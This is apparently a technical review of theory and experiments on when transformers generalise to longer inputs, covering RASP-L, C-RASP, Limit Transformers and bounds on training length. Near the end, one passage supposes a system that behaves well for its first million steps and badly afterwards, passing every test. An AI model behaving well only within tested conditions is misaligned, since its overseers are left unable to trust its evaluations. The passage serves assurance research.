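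The Chomsky hierarchy is a poor general measure of how difficult tasks are for neural networks. Even at its lowest level, the regular languages, tasks vary widely in difficulty for current architectures. Transformers, for example, learn Even Pairs but not parity. According to *Yggdrasil* (2026), state-space models without negative multipliers recognise exactly the star-free languages, which are the regular languages whose automata never have to count in cycles as the parity automaton does. Only some regular languages are star-free, so a developer who knows that a task is regular still doesn't know whether such a model can do it.

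Tasks at a high level of the hierarchy are not always hard for networks. The LSTM, for example, succeeded at Bucket Sort. The hierarchy also does not account for time, numerical error or the form in which a network receives and produces strings, and each of these changed the outcome in at least one experiment. For transformers, a better predictor of success is whether the task can be written as a program in C-RASP, a small language based on counting.

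## Predicting when transformers generalise to longer inputs

Expressivity is a poor guide to length generalisation, as the transformer's failure at parity showed. Another example is the language of strings of a's, b's and e's in which the last symbol other than e is a b. A two-state automaton can recognise this language, and transformers can express it. But *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that transformers trained on it with strings of up to 50 symbols failed on longer ones.

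Even at the training lengths, gradient descent can fail to find a rule that a transformer can express. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) gave networks a list of the links between 2n points. The points formed either one ring or two rings of n points each, and the network had to decide whether two marked points lay on the same ring. A transformer with enough layers can express a rule for this task, but one with 10 million parameters failed to learn it within 100,000 training steps once n reached 7.

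Abbe and colleagues attribute this to the number of input symbols that a network must combine before it gains any information about the answer. For the rings, this number is at least n, because any n − 1 links look the same in both cases. Their measure assumes that the network already knows how often each symbol occurs. That is enough to solve parity, because the number of 1s determines the answer. Parity is therefore one of the easiest tasks by this measure, so something else must explain why transformers fail to generalise on it.

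### Programs shaped like a transformer

In 2021 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. A RASP program turns a sequence into another of the same length. Some operations change each element separately. Another imitates attention by selecting, for each position, the positions that meet a stated condition and averaging their values. The language has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and so cannot repeat a step once for every symbol.

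Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, 2023) considered RASP too permissive to predict what transformers learn. For example, a RASP program may halve a position number to find the middle of a string. A transformer can do this with suitable positional encodings, but those that work for 20 symbols may not work for 50. The researchers' restricted version, RASP-L (L for "learnable"), only lets a program compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, and limits all numbers to small integers.

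They conjectured that a transformer trained to near-perfect performance on its training distribution is likely to generalise to longer inputs if it meets these conditions:

- A single transformer can perform the task at every input length.
- A simple RASP-L program can perform it.
- The training data are diverse enough to rule out any shorter RASP-L program that would go wrong on other inputs.

The conjecture came from a simple model of learning, in which a transformer tends to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits its training data. Solomonoff induction also favours short programs, but Zhou and colleagues chose a programming language to suit the transformer architecture.

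Researchers wrote simple RASP-L programs for four tasks, which were counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a string in which no symbol repeats. Transformers generalised to longer inputs on all four. Those trained to count through sequences of 60 or more numbers, for instance, were almost perfect up to 150. The researchers found no simple program for parity, ordinary addition or copying strings with repeated symbols. On parity and addition, the networks did no better than chance on inputs only five symbols longer than those in training.

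The two copying tasks differ because a string without repeats allows a shortcut. The network can find the symbol it last wrote in the original string and write the one that comes next. But in abaa, a b follows the first a and another a follows the second, so the network must keep track of its exact position.

Zhou and colleagues also used the conjecture to predict the effect of changing a task, which is stronger evidence than agreement with known results. In ordinary addition, the first digit of the answer may depend on a carry from the far end of the sum. They had the network write the answer backwards, so it could work out each carry from the digit it had just written. They also put matching labels on digits with the same place value. With these labels, backward addition has a much shorter RASP-L program than forward addition.

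The researchers tested both versions on 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries. Most networks that wrote the answer backwards got every sum right once the training sums had more than 40 digits, while those that wrote it forwards failed. Forward addition did generalise once the training data included more long carries, as the condition on diversity would suggest.

A weakness of the conjecture is that "no simple program" may only mean that nobody has found one. Huang and colleagues point out that RASP-L lacks a full formal definition, so it is unclear how to prove that a task has no program.

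### Counting programs

C-RASP, which Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024, is defined precisely enough to make such proofs possible. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) calls it the standard formalism for studying the abilities of transformers that, like language models, attend only to earlier positions.

A C-RASP program is a list of lines. Each line gives every position i in the string a value, which is either a count or true or false, and it may use the values from earlier lines. The program accepts the string if its last line is true at the last position. Huang and colleagues added tests of position to the language, and their version has these operations:

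| Operation | Value at position i |
|---|---|
| Symbol test | True if the symbol at i is a given letter |
| Logic | "Not" or "and" applied to earlier lines, or the constant "true" |
| Periodic position test | True at regular intervals, for example whenever i is even |
| Count | The number of positions up to i where an earlier line is true |
| Local count | The same, but only for positions at given short distances from i |
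| Arithmetic | The sum or difference of two counts, or the constant 1 |
| Choice | One of two counts, depending on whether an earlier line is true |
| Comparison | True if one count is no larger than another |

Their example program accepts strings of a's and b's that contain ab. It has five lines, and on the string babba they take these values:

| Line | b | a | b | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
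| 1. Number of a's at the previous position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Line 1 is at least 1 | false | false | true | false | false |
| 3. The symbol is b and line 2 is true | false | false | true | false | false |
| 4. Number of positions so far where line 3 is true | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5. Line 4 is at least 1 | false | false | true | true | true |

The b at the third position follows an a, so line 3 is true there. The next b follows another b, so line 3 is false, but the count in line 4 stays at 1. Line 5 is therefore true at the end, and the program accepts. On bbaa, line 3 is never true, so the program rejects.

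A program for majority, here meaning at least as many 1s as 0s, needs only three lines:

1. C₁(i) = the number of 1s up to position i
2. C₀(i) = the number of 0s up to position i
3. M(i) = true if C₁(i) ≥ C₀(i)

On the input 10110, the counts at the last position are three 1s and two 0s, so the program accepts. Attention suits this kind of program because it computes averages. If position i attends equally to every position up to i, it can compute the proportion of 1s, C₁(i)/i, and the proportion of 0s, C₀(i)/i. Both proportions have the same denominator, so comparing them also compares the counts, and the method works at any length.

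Comparing counts is not enough to determine whether a number is odd or even. Huang and colleagues consider programs without position tests on the strings a, aa, aaa and so on. If a line's value stops changing after some position, any count of that line from then on either stays constant or grows by one at each step. A comparison between sums of such counts therefore also stops changing eventually. Applying this argument line by line, they conclude that beyond some length such a program either accepts all these strings or rejects them all.

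A periodic test can determine whether a string of a's has even length by checking whether its last position is even. This does not work for parity, because 0s between the 1s can shift them to any position. Huang and colleagues prove that no C-RASP program recognises parity, even with periodic tests and local counts.

### The guarantee in the limit

Huang and colleagues prove that an idealised learner generalises to longer inputs on every task that has a C-RASP program. For each length n, the learner selects from the transformers that can take inputs of up to n symbols and give the right output on every input of up to n/2 symbols. It picks one whose complexity is within 1/n of the lowest among them. Under the theorem, whenever n is above some length N₀, the chosen transformer is right on all inputs of up to n symbols, twice the length used to choose it.

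The measure of complexity is called a regulariser. It adds up:

- the number of layers and attention heads
- the number of bits used for each parameter and attention score
- the size of the parameters, and the rank of the matrices that carry information between positions (roughly, how many separate quantities they can pass on)
- the strength of attention that depends on position alone.

The last term penalises links between distant positions that never occurred together in training. Ordinary training has no such term, but Huang and colleagues argue that the usual random starting values keep these links weak in wide networks.

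The proof has to deal with a network that keeps growing. In these transformers every position has its own learned encoding, so a longer input range needs more parameters. The transformers chosen for n = 100 and n = 200 are different networks, and it is not obvious what it means for them to follow the same algorithm. The proof therefore translates each one into a Limit Transformer, a mathematical construct that accepts inputs of any length and that nobody trains. Its parameters have a fixed precision, and a function φ(j, i) adjusts how strongly position i attends to position j. It must also satisfy two conditions:

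- **Periodic:** the positional encodings repeat after some number of positions Δ.
- **Local:** φ depends only on the distance between the two positions and is zero beyond some distance τ.

If a task has a Limit Transformer of this kind, then networks of bounded complexity can perform it at every length, and the learner never has to choose a much more complex one. This limits the number of layers and heads, the precision and the parameter sizes of the candidates. The positional encodings repeat, so a single period specifies them all, and φ is specified by its values at distances up to τ. The regulariser also keeps τ from growing with n, so only finitely many algorithms fit within these limits.

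Each wrong algorithm on a finite list makes a mistake on some input, so there is a length, say 300 symbols, within which every wrong algorithm makes at least one mistake. A learner that fits every input up to that length can then only choose an algorithm that is right at all lengths. The earlier guarantee for finite lists also eliminates bad rules, but it needs training and test inputs from the same source. This argument instead assumes that one algorithm of limited complexity handles both short and long inputs.

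Every C-RASP program translates into a Limit Transformer that meets both conditions. Nobody knows whether the reverse is true. If the program uses no periodic tests or local counts, the guarantee also holds for transformers without positional encodings. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) proves similar guarantees for an extended version of C-RASP, which also covers tasks where the number of distinct symbols grows.

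### Why copying and addition have no such algorithm

To show that these Limit Transformers cannot perform some tasks, Huang and colleagues divide the input between two people. A sender sees only the first N symbols, and a receiver sees only the last N. The receiver wants to work out everything that the network computes in the second half. Positions there can attend to any position in the first half, so the sender might seem to need to pass on all N symbols.

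A much shorter message is enough. Attention scores have limited precision and cannot depend on the exact location of a distant symbol, so the positions in the first half fall into a fixed number of groups, with attention treating all positions in a group alike. For each group, the sender reports the number of positions and the sum of the values stored there. Both take a number of bits proportional to log N, so the whole message has at most C log N bits, where C depends on the network but not on N.

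Now suppose the network could copy every string of 0s and 1s. The receiver could use its predictions to check whether the two halves of the input were identical. This check needs a message of at least N bits, because with fewer bits some different first halves would produce the same message. If C is 100 and the logarithm is to base 2, the message for N = 10,000 has at most 1,329 bits, well short of the 10,000 needed. The network therefore cannot copy strings of every length, nor can it add numbers of every length, because adding 0 to a number copies it. Majority remains possible, since the sender only has to report how many 1s and 0s the first half contains.

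### Testing the prediction

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols. They placed each input at a random point in the network's input range, so that all the positional encodings received some training. They chose the size and settings of the networks based on performance on inputs of up to 100 symbols, then tested the networks on inputs of 101 to 150 symbols.

The table below lists the eight algorithmic tasks. AC⁰, in the last column, is the class of problems solvable by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits without majority gates.

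| Task | Program without position operations | Program with position operations | In AC⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 0s and 1s | Yes | Yes | No |
| Three interleaved majorities | None found | Yes | No |
| Most frequent of 26 letters | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sorting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copying without repeats | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copying with repeats | No | No | Yes |
| Parity | No | No | No |
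| Addition | No | No | Yes |

Transformers with positional encodings generalised to longer inputs on the five tasks that have a program with position operations, and failed on the other three. Transformers without positional encodings generalised on the tasks that have a program without position operations.

The 17 regular languages came from an earlier study in which LSTMs had done well and transformers had given mixed results that nobody could explain. Huang and colleagues found programs for 13 and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalised on the 13 languages with programs and failed on the other four. A string counted as correct only if the network's output was right at every step.

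Circuit complexity predicted these results less well. All the tasks and languages are in TC⁰, which allows majority gates, so being in TC⁰ cannot separate the successes from the failures. Predicting that transformers generalise on exactly the problems in AC⁰ would have been right for only three of the eight tasks. It would have missed all three majority tasks and wrongly included addition and copying with repeats. The same prediction would have been right for 15 of the 17 languages, so C-RASP's advantage over AC⁰ comes mainly from the algorithmic tasks. Predicting success on exactly the star-free languages would have been right for 13 of the 17.

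The agreement is impressive, but most of the tasks came from earlier experiments whose results were already known. AISI asked which theory could have predicted known failures in advance. C-RASP comes close to doing this for these tasks, because its programs and impossibility proofs do not depend on how any network performed. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) adds evidence from inside trained networks, reporting that transformers that generalise to longer inputs often implement simple RASP programs.

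### An exact test for regular languages

For each language, Huang and colleagues had to find a program or prove that none exists. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, published in August 2026, gives an algorithm that decides, for any regular language, whether a program without position operations exists. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the language's syntactic monoid, which is the set of distinct effects that strings can have on the states of the smallest automaton for the language.

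A small difference between two languages can determine whether transformers generalise to longer strings. One language in the paper consists of strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa, and another of strings built from ab and aabb. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols generalised on the language with bbaa but not on the one with aabb.

A running balance, the number of a's so far minus the number of b's, helps explain why. In the language with bbaa, the balance must reach −2 exactly once every time it falls below zero. A program can count how often the balance falls below zero and how often it reaches −2, and check that the two counts agree whenever the balance is back at zero. In the language with aabb, the balance may reach 2 once or not at all each time it rises above zero, so the counts need not agree. The string abaababb is not in this language, because its balance reaches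 2 twice during the second rise. But its balance rises above zero twice and reaches 2 twice in total, like that of the valid string aabbaabb. The algorithm shows that no other C-RASP program can recognise the language with aabb either.

In 1965, Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes published the classical way to break an automaton down into simple groups, which work in cycles, and flip-flops, which remember the latest of two signals. C-RASP cannot express either. Its own basic part is a counter with no upper limit, which is not a finite automaton. The new theory therefore tries to build each automaton from layers of counters. At each step, the algorithm looks for a counter that stays within bounds and provides a new distinction. A C-RASP program exists if the counters eventually capture the whole automaton, but not if the algorithm runs out of useful counters first.

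The theory places these languages in a hierarchy in which each class contains the ones above it:

| Class | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | The smallest automaton never returns to a state it has left | Strings that start with b |
| Regular, with a C-RASP program | Combinations of bracket languages with limited nesting | ab repeated any number of times |
| Star-free | The automaton never counts in cycles | The last symbol other than e is b |
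| Regular | Any finite-state automaton | Parity |

The researchers tested the theory on 125 languages. For each one, they trained transformers without positional encodings to report the automaton's state after every symbol. The training strings had up to 50 symbols, and the test strings had up to 500. The researchers put a separator after each symbol and asked for the state there, so that the networks could not read the state off the current symbol.

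Accuracy stayed close to perfect well beyond the training lengths for languages with a C-RASP program, but fell quickly for the others. Using ten times as much training data did not change this pattern. Results were similar for a further 50 languages with deeper nesting, with training strings of up to 200 symbols.

For each language, the researchers chose the network settings that did best on the longest test strings, then tried up to 1,000 random starting points until they had five networks that were perfect at the training lengths. Because of this selection, the successes, like the best runs in the 2022 experiments, do not show how often training finds the right rule. The failures are more convincing, because even this search found no network that generalised well.

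The exact test applies only to transformers without positional encodings. It gives a negative answer for the language of strings with an even number of a's and no other symbols. Huang and colleagues found that transformers with positional encodings do generalise on this language, which agrees with the original prediction because a periodic position test solves it. No comparable algorithm exists yet for these transformers.

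The results conflict with a 2025 study by Jiaoda Li and Ryan Cotterell, who suggested that transformers consistently fail outside the R-trivial languages. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* notes that Li and Cotterell tested only three languages that have a C-RASP program but are not R-trivial. They also trained their networks to accept or reject whole strings rather than to report states. Either difference might explain the disagreement. If the second does, then how accurately C-RASP predicts generalisation depends on the feedback the network receives during training.

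### What the theory leaves out

The idealised learner always finds a transformer of nearly minimal complexity, whereas ordinary training by gradient descent may not. It must also be right on every short input. There are about 2.25 quadrillion strings of 0s and 1s with up to 50 symbols, but the networks in the algebraic study were trained on at most 100,000 strings per language. Huang and colleagues name both the training process and the sampling of data as open problems.

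The guarantee also does not specify N₀, the length beyond which the learner generalises. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no computable formula can bound the necessary training length for C-RASP programs in general.

Huang and colleagues show that on any task without a suitable Limit Transformer, the learner will keep failing if the test inputs grow fast enough compared with the training inputs. But it might still generalise to inputs twice as long, so the theorem doesn't prove that a transformer must fail on a task without a program. The prediction that it will fail is based mainly on experiments.

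The theory also covers only some positional encodings. The original guarantee applies to transformers with a learned encoding for each position or with no positional encodings. Many language models instead use rotary encodings, which make attention depend on the distance between positions. According to *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026), these are hard to fit into the theory. In principle they can act as periodic position tests, but in practice they behave more like an operation that attends a fixed distance back, and they may worsen length generalisation.

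*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a task that only requires selecting a symbol by its position. The learned rule carried over exactly to longer inputs with rotary encodings, but worked only within the training range with absolute encodings. The two findings are compatible if looking back a fixed distance is enough for that task but not for others. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) allows a broader comparison by training networks of three sizes with nine kinds of positional encoding, including rotary.

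## How long the training examples must be

Huang and colleagues' guarantee holds only beyond an unspecified training length N₀, so a developer who has trained a network on strings of up to 50 symbols cannot tell from it whether 50 is enough. If the network fails on longer strings, the reason may be that N₀ is larger than 50, and it could be 60 or a billion. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* points out that experiments could not distinguish a task that needs impractically long training strings from one on which length generalisation is impossible.

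### Length complexity

Suppose a learner knows that the right rule is on a certain finite list. Some rules on the list may agree on all short strings and differ only on longer ones. The length complexity of the list is the smallest n such that any two different rules on it disagree about at least one string of n symbols or fewer.

As in Huang and colleagues' proof, a learner that has seen every string up to that length, correctly labelled, can rule out all but one of the rules. With only shorter strings, at least two rules may still fit the data, so no learner can guarantee success, however much computing time it has.

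The relevant lists contain all rules up to some complexity c, such as all automata with at most c states. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* proves that a learner that always picks the least complex rule fitting its data never needs strings longer than the length complexity. No efficient general method is known for implementing this idealised learner, because even finding the smallest automaton for a language is NP-hard.

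Strings of up to 2c − 2 symbols are enough to identify an automaton with at most c states. With two states, that means the seven strings of at most two symbols, including the empty string. For example, these strings determine the two-state automaton for parity, which accepts the empty string, 0, 00 and 11, and rejects 1, 01 and 10. It accepts the empty string, so the starting state must be accepting. It rejects 1, so a 1 must lead from there to the other state, which must be rejecting. It accepts 0, so a 0 must leave it in the starting state. From the rejecting state, a 0 must change nothing, since 10 is rejected, and a 1 must lead back to the starting state, since 11 is accepted.

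The result depends on knowing that two states are enough. The rule "accept if the number of 1s among the first 40 symbols is even" needs 81 states, because the machine must also track its position. A learner that must allow for 81 states needs strings of up to 160 symbols, according to the formula. If the right rule is parity, the learner that prefers simple rules will already have found it from the seven short strings, but it cannot determine that it has finished. Someone has to give it an upper limit on the complexity of the right rule. The paper shows that without this limit, a learner cannot always determine when it has finished, even if every language it might have to learn is finite.

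### When a bound can be computed

Only finitely many rules exist up to any given complexity, so their length complexity is always finite. It may still be impossible to compute, or even to compute an upper bound on. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* proves that a computable upper bound exists exactly when some algorithm can decide whether two descriptions define the same language.

If a formula gives a sufficient length N(c), an algorithm can compare two descriptions of complexity c or less by running both on every string of up to N(c) symbols. If they agree on all of these, they agree on strings of every length.

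For the other direction, suppose an algorithm can decide whether two descriptions are equivalent. A second algorithm can then use it to go through all pairs of descriptions up to complexity c and discard those that define the same language. For each remaining pair, it tries longer and longer strings until the two descriptions disagree, which must happen eventually because the languages differ. The length complexity is the length of the longest string needed for any pair.

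Context-free grammars have no computable bound on training length, because no algorithm can decide whether two of them generate the same language. This is true even of linear grammars, in which each rule produces at most one symbol that still has to be rewritten. The palindrome grammar, with rules such as P → 0P0, is linear. It may need only short examples, but no formula gives a safe training length for all grammars of a given size.

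### Bounds for one and two layers

Transformers are harder to analyse than automata, so the first bounds covered small classes of C-RASP programs. The one-layer programs in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* accept a string of length n if

a · (number of 1s) − b · n > d,

where a, b and d are whole numbers no larger than T in size. With a = 2, b = 1 and d = 0, the program accepts strings with more 1s than 0s. Strings whose length is of the order of T² are enough to identify any program of this kind. When d is 0, the reason is simple. The program then checks whether the share of 1s exceeds b/a, and two different fractions with denominators up to T are at least 1/T² apart. In a string of slightly more than T² symbols, the share of 1s can fall between them, so one program accepts the string and the other rejects it.

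The two-layer programs have K heads in the first layer. Each head marks the positions at which the share of 1s so far exceeds its own threshold. The second layer counts each head's marks and compares a weighted sum of the counts with a multiple of the string's length. For these programs, the length of training example that suffices grows like T raised to a power proportional to K, so each extra head multiplies it. The paper conjectures but does not prove that this growth is unavoidable when K is small relative to T.

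The two-layer proof represents each string as a path that rises by one step for every 1. Each head corresponds to a straight line from the origin, and the program's answer depends only on the share of the path that lies above each line. If two programs give different answers for a very long path, the proof constructs a much shorter path that has nearly the same share above each line and for which their answers also differ.

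Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, used a similar idea for Limit Transformers. For any long string, they construct a short one on which each of two networks gives almost the same output as on the long one. Two networks that agree on all short strings must therefore nearly agree on long ones. For one layer, the sufficient length is, up to a constant factor, the larger of

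2^(p/γ) and L²Δ⁷|Σ|⁶τ²/ε².

Here p is the number of bits of precision, γ is the smallest gap between two different attention scores, L is a measure of parameter size, |Σ| is the number of symbols, and ε is the tolerated error. As before, Δ is the period of the positional encodings and τ is the reach of the local attention term. Doubling Δ multiplies the second expression by 128.

The first expression is the length beyond which rounding removes every attention weight except the largest. With 16 bits and a gap of 1, this length is 65,536. Halving the gap raises it to about 4.3 billion. Izzo and colleagues note that attention can reach this pattern at shorter lengths, and leave open whether the gap matters in practice or is a by-product of the proof. Their two-layer bound assumes unlimited precision and grows exponentially with the size of the first layer's parameters.

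They also trained small transformers on tasks with numerical answers, such as the average of the symbols at every pth position. As the test strings got longer, the error levelled off. This plateau was lower when the training strings were longer and higher when p was larger, as the theory predicts. The experiments support the direction of each effect but do not test the exponents in the bound.

All these bounds require agreement on every short string. Izzo and colleagues also prove a bound for average error, which requires the long strings to resemble the short ones in composition. If new symbols may first appear at any length, no bound is possible.

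### Equations disguised as programs

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* shows that the restrictions on the two-layer programs were essential, because no computable bound exists for general C-RASP programs, even with only two layers of counting. The proof relies on Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations whose solutions must be whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution. The paper shows how to turn any such equation into a C-RASP program that accepts at least one string exactly when the equation has a solution.

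The construction first splits the equation into smaller equations of the forms x = c, x + y = z and x · y = z. For example, xy + 5 = w becomes xy = z, v = 5 and z + v = w. A variable's value is the number of times its letter occurs in a string, so xxx means x = 3. The program can then check constants and sums easily, because it only has to compare totals.

Multiplication takes more work, because C-RASP has no operation that multiplies two counts. The trick is to write the product out as repeated addition. With capital letters as spare copies, the string for 2 · 3 = 6 is

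xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY,

where the spaces are only for readability. It contains two x's, three y's and six z's. At every y, the program checks that the number of z's so far minus the number of Z's equals the number of x's. At every Y, it checks that there have been equally many z's and Z's.

At the first y, there are two z's and no Z's, so the difference is 2, which matches the number of x's. By the first Y, there are two z's and two Z's. At the second y, there are four z's and two Z's, so the difference is again 2. Each block of Z's cancels the block of z's before it, so the program can use running totals to check that every block has the right size. Further comparisons check that the letters are in the right order. A second layer of counting confirms that no check fails anywhere in the string.

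The program then joins the strings for all the pieces, with a $ between them, and checks that each variable has the same value in every piece that uses it. It accepts only strings that encode a solution of the whole equation. An algorithm that could tell whether a C-RASP program accepts anything could therefore decide whether the equation has a solution, which no algorithm can do. A program accepts nothing exactly when it is equivalent to one that rejects everything, so no algorithm can decide whether two C-RASP programs are equivalent. By the earlier result, there is then no computable bound on how long the training examples must be.

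The smallest solution of the classical equation x² = 61y² + 1 with y greater than 0 has x = 1,766,319,049. The string that encodes it must contain x² copies of one letter, which is more than three quintillion. A learner trained only on shorter strings would see only rejections, and would reasonably conclude that the rule is to reject everything. Mathematicians know how to solve this equation, but for Diophantine equations in general, nobody can calculate how long the training strings must be to include a solution if one exists.

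The theorem is consistent with the two-layer bounds. The two-layer programs in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* have no constant terms, so they cannot check a condition such as "there are at most four more a's than b's". They also cannot recognise brackets with limited nesting, which general two-layer C-RASP programs can. The networks that Izzo and colleagues study cannot change their output abruptly when a count changes slightly, but the encoding of equations seems to need such jumps to test whether two counts are exactly equal.

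### Transformers with fixed precision

The uncomputability theorem covers transformers that round numbers everywhere except inside attention, which lets a network average over any number of positions. Actual hardware rounds inside attention too. If the smallest positive number it can represent is 1/1,024, attention spread evenly over 5,000 positions gives each one a weight of 1/5,000, which rounds to zero.

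*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves that transformers with fixed precision throughout are equivalent to a weaker form of C-RASP. Programs in this weaker form can add counts and compare the sum with a constant, but they cannot subtract counts or compare them with each other. For example, they can check whether a string has at least five a's, but not whether it has more a's than b's.

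For these programs, the required length has a computable bound that is exponential in the size of the program. To prove this, the paper rewrites each count as a chain of statements about earlier positions. For example, "at least three a's" becomes "there is an a, with an a somewhere before it, and another before that". By a known theorem of logic, if a formula of this kind accepts anything, it accepts some string whose length is at most polynomial in the formula's size. Two programs P and P′ differ exactly when the formula "one of P and P′ accepts and the other rejects" accepts something, so the theorem also bounds the length of the shortest string that tells them apart. The bound is exponential in the size of the program because the rewriting can lengthen the formula exponentially. The number 1,000,000,000 takes only 30 binary digits to write, but counting to it this way takes a chain of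 a billion statements.

No better bound is possible in the worst case. Over an alphabet whose only letter is a, the program "accept if there are exactly 1,000,000,000 a's" accepts a single string, and no shorter string distinguishes it from "reject everything". Similarly, there are one-layer transformers with p bits of precision that accept only strings with at least 2^p a's.

The paper suggests that such lengths help to explain why transformers generalise from 50 symbols to 150, or from 40 to 500, but get worse at greater lengths. This is plausible for rules with large constants. It is less convincing for majority, which has a one-layer program with T = 2, so the bounds give no reason to expect a learner to need long strings. Parity has no C-RASP program, so these results do not explain the failure on parity either.

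### More strings or longer strings

The bounds on exact rules assume that the learner sees every string up to the stated length. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, published in October 2026, gives a bound that depends on both the number and the length of the training strings. This bound applies to transformers with any number of layers, fixed precision and no positional encodings.

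Suppose a network trains on N strings drawn at random from all strings of at most K symbols, over an alphabet of s symbols, and fits them all. Then with high probability its error rate, for any maximum test length from K upwards, is at most

ρB / (N · a(K)), with a(K) = Pr[Bin(K, 1/s) ≥ C].

Bin(K, 1/s) is the number of successes in K independent trials, each with probability 1/s. The factor ρ is s/(s − 1), which is at most 2. B measures how many examples the task needs at a fixed length, and C limits how long a string must be to expose a difference between the network and the right rule.

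The role of C is clearest in an automaton that reads a string and records whether the network and the right rule have given different outputs so far. With fixed precision, this automaton never returns to a state it has left, and it changes state at most C times before it settles permanently. Until it settles, at least one of the s symbols changes its state, so a random symbol does so with probability at least 1/s. The chance that it settles within K symbols is therefore at least a(K).

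Let q be the probability that the network and the rule ever disagree on an endless random string. At least a fraction a(K) of these disagreements have appeared by the Kth symbol. The error rate at the training lengths is therefore at least q · a(K)/ρ, where ρ allows for training strings shorter than K. Ordinary learning theory limits this error rate to B/N, so q is at most ρB/(a(K)N). The error rate at any test length is at most q.

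B replaces ln|H| in the guarantee for finite lists. The idealised learner draws random parameter settings until one fits all the training data, so it needs few examples if a large share of settings compute the right rule. This share is relatively large when a small transformer can compute the rule, because a larger transformer can copy the small one in some of its parameters and leave many others free. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) counts the parameters that must take particular values, using C-RASP programs to estimate how many examples a transformer needs.

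For two symbols and C = 10, a(K) is the chance of at least ten heads in K tosses of a fair coin. The table is based on the assumption that 1,000 strings would be enough if a(K) were 1.

| Maximum training length K | a(K) | Strings needed | Total symbols, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 1,024,000 | 10,240,000 |
| 15 | 0.151 | 6,628 | 99,420 |
| 20 | 0.588 | 1,701 | 34,020 |
| 25 | 0.885 | 1,130 | 28,250 |
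| 30 | 0.979 | 1,022 | 30,660 |

Increasing the string length from 10 to 20 reduces the number of strings needed by a factor of about 600. Below length 10, a(K) is zero and no number of strings gives a guarantee. Beyond about length 25, lengthening the strings uses more symbols than it saves. The paper proves that a length of s · C, here 20, gives a bound within a factor of two of the best possible for any total number of symbols that is at least s · C.

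A different proof would not remove the trade-off, because the paper shows that for some families of rules and inputs, a learner's average error must be at least B/(8N · a(K)), for a suitable B. The bound also extends to symbols with unequal frequencies. If the symbol that moves the automaton forward appears once in 1,000 places, ten steps forward take about 10,000 symbols on average.

But C = 10 is only an illustration. The paper gives two formulas for C and uses the smaller result. With 16-bit numbers and attention heads of size 64, one formula contains the factor 65,536^65, which has 314 digits. The other avoids that factor but grows quickly with the size of the alphabet and the number of layers. The paper also proves that any such limit must grow with the number of values the hardware can represent. According to the paper, its bounds give rates of growth, not realistic numbers for a particular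 model.

#### Experiments with length and number

The paper therefore tests the shape of the trade-off. It reports experiments with ordinary gradient-based training on three families of tasks:

- detecting whether a string has alternated between blocks of a's and b's at least k times, counting blocks;
- detecting whether all k letters of an alphabet have occurred;
- listing the letters that have followed the current letter earlier in the string.

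The researchers ran each setting with ten random seeds and kept only the runs that fitted the training data perfectly. When they compared the length of training examples with the number of examples, they tested the networks on strings five times as long as those in training.

Tasks that need a larger transformer required both longer and more numerous training strings. Using longer strings greatly reduced the number needed, as predicted. In the task with 15 letters, for example, only about three in a million random strings of 15 symbols contain all the letters, while about 60 per cent of strings of 50 symbols do, so a training set of the shorter strings would contain almost no positive examples.

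The bound grows with the size of the trained network, but size had little effect in the experiments, so the theory is too pessimistic on this point. The choice of tasks and the exclusion of imperfect runs also favoured agreement between theory and experiment. The results support the advice to include long examples, but they do not validate a formula for how long the examples must be.

Longer training examples also helped with addition, where larger models had not. According to *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Nogueira and colleagues found in 2021 that models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on 15-digit sums, could not add 20-digit numbers. Models trained on 30-digit sums could generalise to 60 digits, and extra data beyond a certain amount made little difference. However, addition has no C-RASP program, so none of the bounds explains this generalisation to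 longer sums.

### From a bound to assurance

The uncomputability theorem does not strictly apply to real hardware, which has fixed precision. The bound that does apply is of little practical use to a developer because it is exponential in the number of bits of precision, p. With 32 bits, 2^p is about 4.3 billion symbols. Fixed precision also excludes majority, although trained transformers do generalise on it at the lengths tested. No one has yet found a class of rules wide enough to describe what networks learn and narrow enough to have usable bounds, and *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* lists finding one as an open question.

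The worst cases may be rare, since language models don't need to recognise solutions of Diophantine equations, and most useful rules may have short distinguishing strings. But the counting example is less unusual, because a system that behaves well for its first million steps and badly afterwards follows a short program of the same kind. Like any saferous system, it would pass every test that stayed within its safe condition. The main reason to doubt that training would produce it is an assumed inductive bias towards simpler rules.

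*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* argues that its negative result must also hold for gradient descent, since even a learner with perfect data and unlimited computing time cannot overcome it. This is right about guarantees, but it does not imply that gradient descent will fail on a particular task. The simplicity-seeking learner, for example, finds parity from seven strings even though it cannot prove that it has finished.

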